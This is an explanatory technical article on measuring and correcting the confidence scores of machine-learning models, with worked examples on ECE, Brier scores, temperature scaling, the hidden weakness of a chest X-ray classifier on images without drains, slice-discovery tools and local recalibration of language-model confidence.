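# Revising a model's confidence scores after an adversarial weakness is found

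## What a confidence score says and how it is corrected

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that a machine-learning model, or a person evaluating it, gives as the chance that an answer is right. People use these scores to decide which answers to act on. For example, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a doctor should take over when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. This works only if confidence drops on the cases the network gets wrong, and often it doesn't. Researchers who attack a model on purpose, or who examine its errors more closely, find kinds of input on which the model fails while its score stays near 1. Someone then has to work out what the score should have been and what else has to change with it.

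Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, labels 9,900 of 10,000 images correctly. A hundred of the images have a watermark in one corner, and the classifier labels only 30 of those correctly. It labels 9,870 of the other 9,900 correctly, or 99.7%. If it gives every answer a confidence score of 0.99, the score matches its overall accuracy but is 69 percentage points too high for the watermarked images. These images form an input class, meaning a kind of input that shares a feature. Someone who looks only at the average accuracy won't notice the problem with this class.

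### Where the number comes from

Most classifiers produce a confidence score in the process of choosing a label. The network computes one raw output (a logit) for each possible label, and the softmax function converts these to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability is used as the score, so a score of 0.94 on an image means that the model gives its chosen label a 94% probability of being correct for that image. Language models also output probabilities, but for the next fragment of text. A low probability on "Paris" may only mean that the model was about to phrase the same answer differently.

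Another way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask it for a percentage. This stated confidence also applies to a single answer, but the model generates it as text, so it need not match the output probabilities. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) therefore reports results for the two separately. Stated confidence is practical because anyone can collect it, even from models whose internals are closed.

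An evaluator's test accuracy is a different sort of claim because it describes a system or a family of tasks rather than a particular answer. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because the test questions are a sample. Neither figure justifies reading a 99% test result as "this answer is 99% likely to be right".

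### Measuring the match between scores and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct. In symbols, P(answer correct | score = p) = p for all p between 0 and 1. This definition covers only the label the model picks. A stricter one also requires the probabilities of all the other labels to match their frequencies.

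Since scores can take any value, evaluators group answers into bins with similar scores, say 0.8 to 0.9. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may come from only a few answers.

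Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.05.

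Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration, but it is fairly fragile. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 70 are right. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the model is overconfident by 0.1 in one bin and underconfident by 0.1 in the other, so the ECE is 0.1. If all 200 answers go in a single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) name this dependence on binning as a major limitation, along with sensitivity to small test sets.

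The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Some papers sum the squares over all labels instead, so their figures are not comparable with these. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.8 gets the best expected result by reporting 0.8. It also penalises replacing every score with the model's overall accuracy, a trick that ECE rewards. In the original example, every score would become 0.7, because the model was right 140 times out of 200.

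| Scores for the 200 answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as the model gave them | 0.05 | 0.205 |
| 0.8 and 0.6, matching each group's accuracy | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.210 |

The flat 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but no longer shows which answers are safer. It ties with the best row on ECE, but its Brier score is worse than that of the uncorrected scores. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) use this argument to justify ranking corrections by the Brier score. A correction that uses only the scores cannot make them better at telling cases apart, so any improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration.

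*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) reports Brier scores, where lower is better, for the stated confidence of 15 language models. The best two scored 0.103 and the worst named model scored 0.367. Someone guessing among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, so the worst named model's percentages were much less useful than stating 25% every time. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

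### Correcting the scores of a trained model

Recalibration changes a trained model's confidence scores without retraining the model. The evaluator sets aside some inputs with known answers, compares the model's scores on those inputs with the results, and fits a function that turns old scores into new ones.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. It takes the raw output z and returns σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and it chooses the numbers a and b that make the known results most probable. Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape. It fits a staircase that may never go down as the score rises, placing the steps so as to minimise the squared error. On the 200 answers above both give the same result: 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.6 stays put. (For Platt scaling, a is about 0.55 and b about 0.18, with the raw output recovered from the score as ln(p/(1 − p)).)

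Temperature scaling divides every raw output by a single adjustable number, the temperature T, before the softmax. Suppose the raw outputs for three labels are 4, 1 and 0. At T = 1, which changes nothing, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the top label gets 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. At T = 2, the raw outputs become 2, 0.5 and 0, the exponentials are 7.4, 1.6 and 1, and the top label gets 0.74. The order of the labels is the same, so the model gives the same answer with less confidence. A temperature below 1 raises the model's confidence, and at T = 0.5 the top label gets 0.997. The evaluator picks the T that makes the correct labels of the set-aside inputs most probable, a search that takes a fraction of a second.

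Temperature scaling adjusts confidence scores using a single number, which is often enough. Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling cut the network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Guo and colleagues also found that the networks of their day were generally overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, report that newer image models tend to be underconfident on familiar data. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one of these newer models, ConvNeXt, from 9.4% to 1.6%.

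When the score is a plain chance of being right, temperature scaling can't move it across 0.5, however large T gets. *Wired for Overconfidence*, a 2026 paper on stated confidence, gives an ECE of 0.568 for a small Llama model on a set of factual questions. An overconfident model with a gap that large must be wrong more often than not, so its scores needed to fall well below 0.5. This probably explains why temperature scaling lowered the ECE only to 0.302, while Platt scaling, which can also shift the whole curve, lowered it to 0.008. On a different test, where the ECE started at 0.176, the two methods did about equally well.

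Isotonic regression is more flexible still, but the evidence on it is mixed. *BAS* (2026) applied it to the confidence of five language models on short factual questions and reduced ECE from between 60% and 90% to low single digits, mostly with quite small sets of fitting data. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) warns that the method overfits on sets of the size usual in software engineering. The disagreement may come partly from how calibration is measured. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments on image and tabular data and found that staircase-shaped corrections do well on ECE but often worsen the Brier score, while smooth curves do well on both. They also found that recalibration does not always help. Most methods improved on the uncorrected scores for image models, but none did so consistently for older models on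 tabular data with only two possible labels. With three or more labels, one method did stand out on the same kind of model.

### What recalibration takes for granted

All of these methods assume that future inputs will resemble the ones used for fitting. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the data for training, fitting and testing come from the same distribution. If this assumption fails, the scores can become inaccurate. In the watermark example, if watermarked images went from 1% of the traffic to 20%, the same classifier would be right about 86% of the time, but every score would still be 0.99.

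Real changes in the data do this kind of damage. Hekler and colleagues fitted corrections on ordinary photographs and applied them to artificially corrupted ones. Mild corruption did little harm. At the two most severe levels, temperature scaling left a model named EVA worse calibrated than no correction did, by 0.018 and 0.034 ECE. The likely reason is that EVA was underconfident on clean photographs, so the correction raised its scores, and corruption then lowered its accuracy below them. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image models and tested them under natural changes such as a new mammography scanner. Mixing a few unrelated images into the fitting data helped single models most, though gains under changed conditions often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

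The methods also assume that two inputs with equal scores can be treated alike. A correction based only on the score cannot lower 0.99 for watermarked images and keep it for the rest. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give the example of a calibrated cancer-risk model that assigns 0.6 to a group in which everyone in one subgroup has cancer, but only 20% of another subgroup do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* that such opposite errors cancel out when they are aggregated by score.

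An adversary can deliberately break both assumptions by changing the model's inputs and by concentrating on inputs where the score is most wrong.

### The vocabulary of attacks

Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs on which a system fails. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* distinguishes it from model testing, which checks whether a system performs as advertised, and from field testing with human users in realistic settings. Because a red team chooses inputs that cause failures, the failure rate it finds does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

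An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen to make a model fail. The NIST (2025) glossary defines the term more narrowly, covering only modified inputs. In the classic form, a change too small for a person to notice makes the model switch to a wrong label. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) built attacks that instead leave the label unchanged and distort only the confidence. They found that existing corrections, including temperature scaling, have serious limits against these attacks.

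Adversarial training means training a model on inputs produced by attacks against it, so that it learns to handle them. An adaptive attack is one designed after a system's defence is in place, using whatever the attacker knows about that defence. This is a harder test, because almost any defence will stop the attack its designers had in mind.

### What there is to revise

After a red team reports a weakness, "fixing the confidence" can mean changing any of four things, and changing one does not change the others.

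Changing the confidence scores is the easiest fix. The model's answers stay the same, but the scores match its actual accuracy more closely, either on average or, if the evaluator can recognise the weak class of inputs, for that class alone.

The threshold is the score above which somebody acts on an answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes confidence as a guide to accepting, ranking and combining outputs. The right threshold depends on how much harm errors do. If acting on a right answer gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses 7, acting is worthwhile only above 0.875. With the uncorrected scores from the earlier example, the 100 answers at 0.9 are above that threshold, and acting on them gains 80 and loses 140. After recalibration to 0.8, they all fall below it. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would also have excluded them, without changing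 the scores. Neither change helps with the watermarked images while they have the same 0.99 score as all the others, because any threshold that excludes them excludes all 10,000.

Changing the model, by adversarial training or other means, is the only one of these steps that can turn wrong answers into right ones. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* makes the same distinction, noting that recalibration adjusts only the confidence estimates, while modifying the model may change both calibration and accuracy. A changed model therefore needs new measurements, because a temperature that suited the old model may not suit the new one.

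The watermark problem undermines a published claim such as "99% accurate" as a forecast for a customer whose images mostly carry watermarks. The figure is still correct as benchmark accuracy, since the classifier labeled 9,900 of the 10,000 benchmark images correctly. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting in 2026 on a NIST draft about benchmark evaluations, called accuracy necessary but insufficient. They had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, and said their preliminary results were consistent with field reports of a gap between benchmark scores and performance in use. A developer can recalibrate the scores, move the threshold and retrain the model without updating the percentage on the product page.

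## A chest X-ray classifier whose overall figure hid a weak input class

The watermarked images in the previous section were invented, but a real classifier for collapsed lungs had much the same problem. In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A drain is easy to see on an X-ray, but a small collapse may not be. Many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" show a patient who already has a drain, so a classifier can do well on them by detecting the tube.

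In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a copy of CheXNet, a network that checks for 14 conditions. Its data came from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax image in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them.

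The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random image with the condition gets a higher score than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. When the network reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time on images with drains and 60% on images without. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for this problem, in which a label covers several unrecorded input classes and the model does much worse on some of them.

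A drain means that a doctor has already found and treated the collapse. Treated cases are usually benign, but an untreated pneumothorax can kill. A tool that reads X-rays is therefore most useful for patients whose collapse nobody has noticed yet. Those patients have no drain, and the overall figure of 0.87 mostly describes patients who have one.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on two public collections and found that the confidence score for pneumothorax was also consistently higher when a drain was present, whether or not the lung had collapsed. An untreated collapse therefore tends to get a low score, which amounts to a confident "no".

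An independent test in Munich gave worse results. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, ran CheXNet on 6,258 X-rays of patients lying down. The AUC for telling collapsed lungs without a tube from healthy lungs with one was between 0.48 and 0.59, depending on the size of the collapse. For collapsed lungs with a tube and healthy lungs without one, it was between 0.80 and 0.88. The first comparison is deliberately harsh, because relying on the tube always gives the wrong answer. But on 563 emergency X-rays without any tubes, the AUC was still only 0.72, against 0.96 for the consensus of three radiology residents. The network's original publication had reported an AUC of 0.889.

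Newer models may still have this problem. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) reports that large pretrained medical models, with only a simple classifier trained on top, did no better than guessing on small lung collapses without a chest tube, though most did well when a tube was present. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found that most models trained on images paired with text did better on X-rays with chest tubes than on those without.

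*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks more encouraging for a model of this kind, with an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. However, the model was overconfident on both classes, and some drain labels were wrong. Of five images the researchers inspected, three were labelled "no drain" but showed a drain. Errors like these could make a real gap look smaller.

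### How a total hides a class

Overall accuracy is the sum of each input class's share of the inputs times the accuracy on that class:

overall accuracy = share₁ × accuracy₁ + share₂ × accuracy₂ + …

Suppose 95% of inputs belong to a class on which the model is 99.9% accurate, and 5% to a class on which it is 62% accurate. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.62 = 0.949 + 0.031 = 0.98. A model that is 98% accurate on both classes has the same overall accuracy, so you can't distinguish the two models by overall accuracy alone.

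Overall accuracy limits how badly the classifier can do on one class, since a class can't contain more errors than the whole test set. The error rate on a class is at most (1 − overall accuracy) / (the class's share of the test set). If overall accuracy is 98%, the classifier must be right on at least 60% of a class that makes up 5% of the test set, but it could be wrong on every image in a class that makes up 2%.

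The same sum works for sensitivity, the fraction of sick patients that a classifier finds. It works for AUC only if all the classes are compared against the same healthy images. That apparently wasn't the case for the drains, because 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 is 0.91 rather than 0.87.

The smaller the weak class, the less its errors lower the overall accuracy. The table shows this for a test set of 10,000 images, using the same two accuracies as the example and changing only each class's share of the images.

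| Share of the weak class | Its images | Its errors | Errors on all other images | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 190 | about 10 | 98.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 38 | about 10 | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 4 | about 10 | 99.9% |

In the last row, the overall figure effectively hides the failure. Chance alone moves the ten or so ordinary errors up or down by about six between test sets, so nobody would notice four more. A weak class is generally hidden when its share times its accuracy gap is smaller than the margin of error of the total. Here that happens below a share of about 0.16%, or 16 images in 10,000. This threshold assumes that someone knows the total should be 99.9%. Usually nobody does, so even the 5% class stays hidden.

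Once someone has identified the class, a few test cases are enough to reveal a problem. At 62% accuracy, the model will get at least two of ten images wrong about 94% of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time if it were 98% accurate on the class. Measuring the accuracy takes more cases, about 90 for a margin of error of 10 percentage points and about 360 for a margin of 5.

Only cases from the weak class help measure its error rate. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) proves a bound on the gap between a group's measured and true error rates. The bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases from that group. A random test set of 10,000 images would contain about ten cases from a class that makes up 0.1% of inputs, so getting 90 cases would take about 90,000 images.

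Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give a real example of such small numbers. A network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones, missing about four. Four misses are enough to show that the network is worse on subtle fractures, but with 38 cases the 90% figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

### Finding classes that nobody has named

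Someone had to think of drains before they could be counted. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find weak input classes. Experts can list and label subtypes in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. An auditor can look through the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare pattern. The third way is to have an algorithm group the images and then check which groups contain many errors.

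Hospital records are often little help in finding a weak input class. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures don't always correspond to the information available to developers.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple clustering method on the pneumothorax images. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method did not usefully separate the classes on limb X-rays.

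Slice discovery is the general name for the algorithmic approach, where a "slice" is an input class. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a widely used method with three steps.

1. **Embed.** A separate network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. Domino uses networks such as CLIP, which learned from images with captions. These networks can embed phrases in the same space as images.

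2. **Slice.** A statistical model sorts the images into groups. It assumes that each group has a typical embedding, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of answers from the classifier. The method looks for the groups that make the observed data most probable, that is, the groups that maximise

   Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group j) × P(embedding i | j) × P(label i | j)^γ × P(answer i | j)^γ

Here i indexes the images and j the groups. The number γ sets how much the labels and answers count compared with appearance. At γ = 0 the model groups images by appearance alone. A larger γ favours groups with a single kind of error, such as collapsed lungs that the classifier called healthy.

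3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common label. It then searches a long list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches what is left. In a group of untreated collapses, the subtraction should remove what all collapsed lungs have in common and leave what is peculiar to this group.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training teaches classifiers to ignore irrelevant variation, so a classifier's own embeddings may not contain the feature that causes its errors. On everyday photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues did much better with CLIP embeddings than with the classifier's own. The advantage was much smaller when the weakness came from a correlation, as it does with drains. This makes sense, because a classifier that relies on drains has to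 represent them somewhere.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known weak class. Domino found the class in only 36% of them, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and it produced the exact name of the class in 35% of settings. For correlations in everyday photographs, Domino's grouping step did worse than a crude baseline that sorted images only by their correct label and the classifier's answer. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give practitioners a false sense of security.

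### Checking what the tools find

To diagnose a weakness from a group of images, a person still has to work out what the images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right. They showed 15 computer science students groups of everyday photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some groups came from Domino, some from another tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, the students wrote down where they thought the model did badly.

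The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the model's average for that object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
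| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group were correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the tools' groups in general. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the tools pick out the errors within a kind of image and leave out similar images that the model got right. The three participants who saw each group all gave the same description for only a quarter of the tools' groups.

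A description of the weak input class should count as a guess until someone has checked it on new images. A radiologist who sees twenty missed collapses might blame their small size when the classifier is really missing them because there is no drain in the image. Testing it on new images of small collapses with drains, and of large ones without, would help separate the two explanations.

Olesen and colleagues did this kind of check on real X-rays. Their own slice discovery method again pointed to drains, and it also suggested that ECG cables might be affecting the classifier's results for atelectasis, a different lung condition. They labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst groups. Among patients without atelectasis, ECG cables appeared in 95% of images in the worst group and 10% in the best group. Among patients with atelectasis, the figures were 50% and 99%, respectively. One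 would expect this pattern if the classifier treated cables as a sign of disease.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, asked whether slice discovery reveals more than the usual breakdown by age, sex and other recorded attributes. They removed the correct labels from Domino's grouping step so that it could also run on new images without a diagnosis. They added two artificial marks to chest X-rays and treated one as unknown. A breakdown by the known mark missed the accuracy gap caused by the unknown one, but Domino's groups reflected it.

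The task was to detect an enlarged heart on unaltered chest X-rays. The method consistently found groups with accuracy below 60%, while accuracy in most groups was around 90%. The breakdown by 20 recorded attributes found no group that weak. The weak groups did not match age, sex or ethnicity well, so it is still unclear what a doctor should look for in them.

The same study found a group of skin lesions, 721 benign and 17 malignant, on which the classifier was only 5% accurate. Because so few were malignant, nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. This may be less of a discovery than it seems, because the method groups images partly by the classifier's answers. It can therefore collect the lesions that the classifier calls malignant, and when cancer is this rare, most of those calls may well be wrong.

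*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent method that tries to tie the explanation to the model's own reasoning. It uses concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "medium size", and then choose a label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE takes the images the model got wrong and changes one predicted concept at a time to see which concepts most affect the label. It then groups the images by the model's raw outputs for those concepts and describes each group by the concepts whose change would most affect which images belong to it.

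In one benchmark, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background and most photographs of landbirds have land. CB-SLICE was used to find the exceptions. On average, 83% of the ten most typical images in its best-matching groups belonged to the class it was meant to find, compared with 62% for Domino on the same model. CB-SLICE also showed that some landbirds on water were misclassified partly because the model got their size wrong, which the background alone would not explain.

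These results may not carry over to hospitals. *GH-ESD* (2025) observes that benchmarks for slice discovery mostly contain simplified correlations, and Konforti and colleagues tested on birds, faces, pets and handwritten digits. CB-SLICE also needs a good list of concepts. The bird benchmark's list included the background, which was the right answer. On chest X-rays, the method could directly identify drains as the cause of errors only if "drain" was already on the list.

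### What a clinic can do with the score

Once a clinic knows about the weak class, the simplest step is to report it separately. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises evaluating AI systems independently on each relevant subset, which it notes is an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. For the copy of CheXNet, the clinic would show 0.94 for X-rays with a drain and 0.77 for those without, next to the overall 0.87. Individual patients' scores would stay the same, so doctors would have to remember to distrust a "no pneumothorax" when there is no drain.

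The clinic could instead lower the confidence score for the weak class, which for a "no" means raising the stated chance of a collapse. This requires software that recognises the class as each image arrives. That seems feasible for drains. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector that found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate overall.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, recalibrated scores separately for images with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both. Before the correction, a collapsed lung without a drain scored higher than a healthy lung with one only 23% of the time, compared with 73% afterwards. Ranking accuracy on the easy comparison, a collapsed lung with a drain against a healthy lung without one, fell from 99.5% to 73%. These figures are rough because the test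 set had only 100 images.

Recalibrating the scores for patients without drains does not necessarily find more of the untreated patients. It can't separate the sick patients in that class from the healthy ones any better than the old scores did, so the clinic could catch the same people by lowering the threshold for the class.

The last option is to withhold the score for the weak class. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* does something similar, stating that its model is not meant to be relied on for small collapses. This works when the weak class is a small part of the model's job, but most of this classifier's job is reading X-rays of patients without drains. In the Munich data, 73% of the X-rays had no drain, including all 394 untreated collapses. A clinic that withheld the score for those images would need another model, or a retrained one,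 to help find the untreated collapses.

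## Language models whose errors in confidence cancel out

The chest X-ray classifier was less accurate on images without drains, so anyone who counted its errors by class could have found the weakness. Overall calibration measures can completely miss errors in confidence, because a model can be overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, give the example of a language model that names US state capitals and supplies academic citations. It is probably much better at naming capitals, but its scores can still be perfectly calibrated over the two tasks together.

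Suppose the model answers 500 questions of each kind and gives every answer a score of 0.7.

| Questions | Answers | Right | Accuracy minus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 500 | 425 (85%) | +0.15 |
| Academic citations | 500 | 275 (55%) | −0.15 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 0 |

All 1,000 answers fall in one bin of the reliability diagram, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. As with the watermarked images, a correction based only on the confidence score can't help. The Brier score is 0.21, and it would fall to 0.1875 if confidence were 0.85 for the capitals and 0.55 for the citations.

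Errors in confidence also cancel out on real data. *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* reports that models with near-perfect expected calibration error can be badly miscalibrated at some values of a feature of the data, and can remain so after recalibration. Someone has to choose which feature to check with that approach. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar try to find the affected questions without knowing in advance what they have in common.

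### The miscalibration field

They define the miscalibration field as the expected value of correctness minus confidence at a given input:

δ(x) = E[Y − f(X) | X = x]

Here Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and f(X) is the confidence score. The field is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident, so it is −0.15 for the citations and +0.15 for the capitals. A reliability diagram shows the average of Y − f(X) over all inputs with the same score, which is zero in this example.

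Nobody can measure the error in a model's confidence on a single question. Detommaso and colleagues point out that the answer to a fixed question may be either right or wrong, in which case its "probability" of being right is 1 or 0. An average over similar questions is more informative, but someone or something has to decide which questions are similar.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar start with the residual of each labelled answer, which is its correctness minus its confidence. At a confidence of 0.7, the residual is +0.3 if the answer is right and −0.7 if it is wrong. A single residual is therefore very weak evidence of whether the model is generally overconfident or underconfident.

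A small neural network then learns which questions to treat as similar. It takes the language model's hidden state, the numbers that the model computes internally on reading the prompt, and turns it into a new list of 128 numbers. This list is the question's learned representation, and questions with nearby lists count as similar. To estimate the field at a question x, the method averages the residuals of labelled training questions and gives closer ones more weight:

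δ̂(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here rᵢ is the residual of training question i, φ is the small network, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. K is a kernel, and this kind of averaging is called kernel smoothing.

Training adjusts the network to maximize the average of δ̂². If the network groups questions about capitals with questions about citations, their residuals cancel and δ̂ is close to zero everywhere. If it separates them, δ̂ is ±0.15 and the average of δ̂² is 0.0225. Training therefore teaches the network to separate questions on which the model errs in opposite directions.

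The network could inflate the average square of δ̂ by placing every question far from all the others. Each δ̂ would then equal the question's own residual, and the average square would be 0.21, about nine times the result without this shortcut, but only because the network had memorised which answers happened to be right. To prevent this, the training objective penalises any question whose neighbours have a total weight below 20. The researchers choose the σ and penalty strength that give the best Brier score when δ̂ is added to the scores of a separate validation set.

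The estimated field can also be used to correct the scores, which is called local recalibration. Simply adding δ̂ could push a score of 0.95 above 1. The method instead moves each score part of the way towards 0 or 1:

- if δ̂ is negative, new score = f − f × tanh(α|δ̂|)
- otherwise, new score = f + (1 − f) × tanh(α|δ̂|)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the new score always stays in range. A single number α, chosen on the validation set, controls how strong the correction is. In the example, no value of α makes the scores match the accuracies of both classes exactly. The value with the best Brier score, about 1.76, gives scores of 0.52 for the citations and 0.78 for the capitals, compared with accuracies of 0.55 and 0.85. It still achieves about 86% of the possible improvement in the Brier score.

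Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tried the method on artificial data, where they knew the true field. One test had three clusters of points, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. The errors cancelled out, so the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the estimated field still had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. The method did worst when the errors were both small and quick to change between regions.

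### Results on twelve language models

The main experiment used twelve models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Assistant training can worsen calibration, and base models' scores tend to cover a wider range.

Three of the four datasets contain multiple-choice questions. MedMCQA covers medicine, and MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, cover many subjects. For these, the confidence score was the probability the model gave its chosen letter, after rescaling so that the probabilities of the available letters summed to 1. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot replies and records which one a person preferred. There the score was the model's probability that the person preferred the first reply.

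For each of the 48 model-dataset pairs, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar learned the field on 80% of the data and tested it on a held-out 10%. They classed test items with δ̂ below −0.05 as overconfident and those with δ̂ above 0.05 as underconfident. They then compared the calibration error of the worse class with that of the whole test set, using a smoothed version of ECE that averages over nearby scores instead of using bins.

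In 18 of the 48 pairs, the worse class's error exceeded the global error by at least 0.06. Thirteen of these pairs involved the chatbot replies or MMLU. The largest gap, about 0.13, was for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model judging replies. Many other pairs had a gap close to zero, so the problem is common but far from universal.

The worse class was usually large, though it is unclear how large. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state that it held an average of 41% of test items across the 18 pairs, but the sizes they list for those pairs average only 26%. The smallest class, for one Gemma model on MMLU-Pro, is suspicious because it held only 0.7% of the test set, or about eight questions.

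A search for the worst class will find a gap even in noise. The researchers checked for this in six of the pairs by shuffling the labels of the training and validation data and rerunning the whole method 20 times. In all six, the real gap was larger than the average shuffled one. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had a gap of 0.135 with real labels and 0.063 with shuffled ones, and a smaller Qwen model had gaps of 0.083 and 0.040, so perhaps half of each model's real gap came from the search itself. In the other four pairs, the shuffled gap was 0.025 or less.

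Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved calibration over the whole dataset, but they were less consistent within the discovered classes and often worsened calibration on items that were already well calibrated. Local recalibration reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident class without harming the rest. Its advantage over isotonic regression on the worst class was greatest where the field varied most, as one would expect. The comparison somewhat favours the local method, because its own field defined the classes, while the other two methods used only the score.

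It is much harder to say what the items in a class have in common. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar plotted the learned representation of MMLU-Pro questions for one model, the overconfident and underconfident regions each contained a mixture of subjects. A developer could lower the scores in an overconfident region but couldn't tell users which questions to be careful with. Averaging over the language model's original hidden states, without the extra network, found a class with above-average error in only 58% of pairs, compared with 80% for the learned representation.

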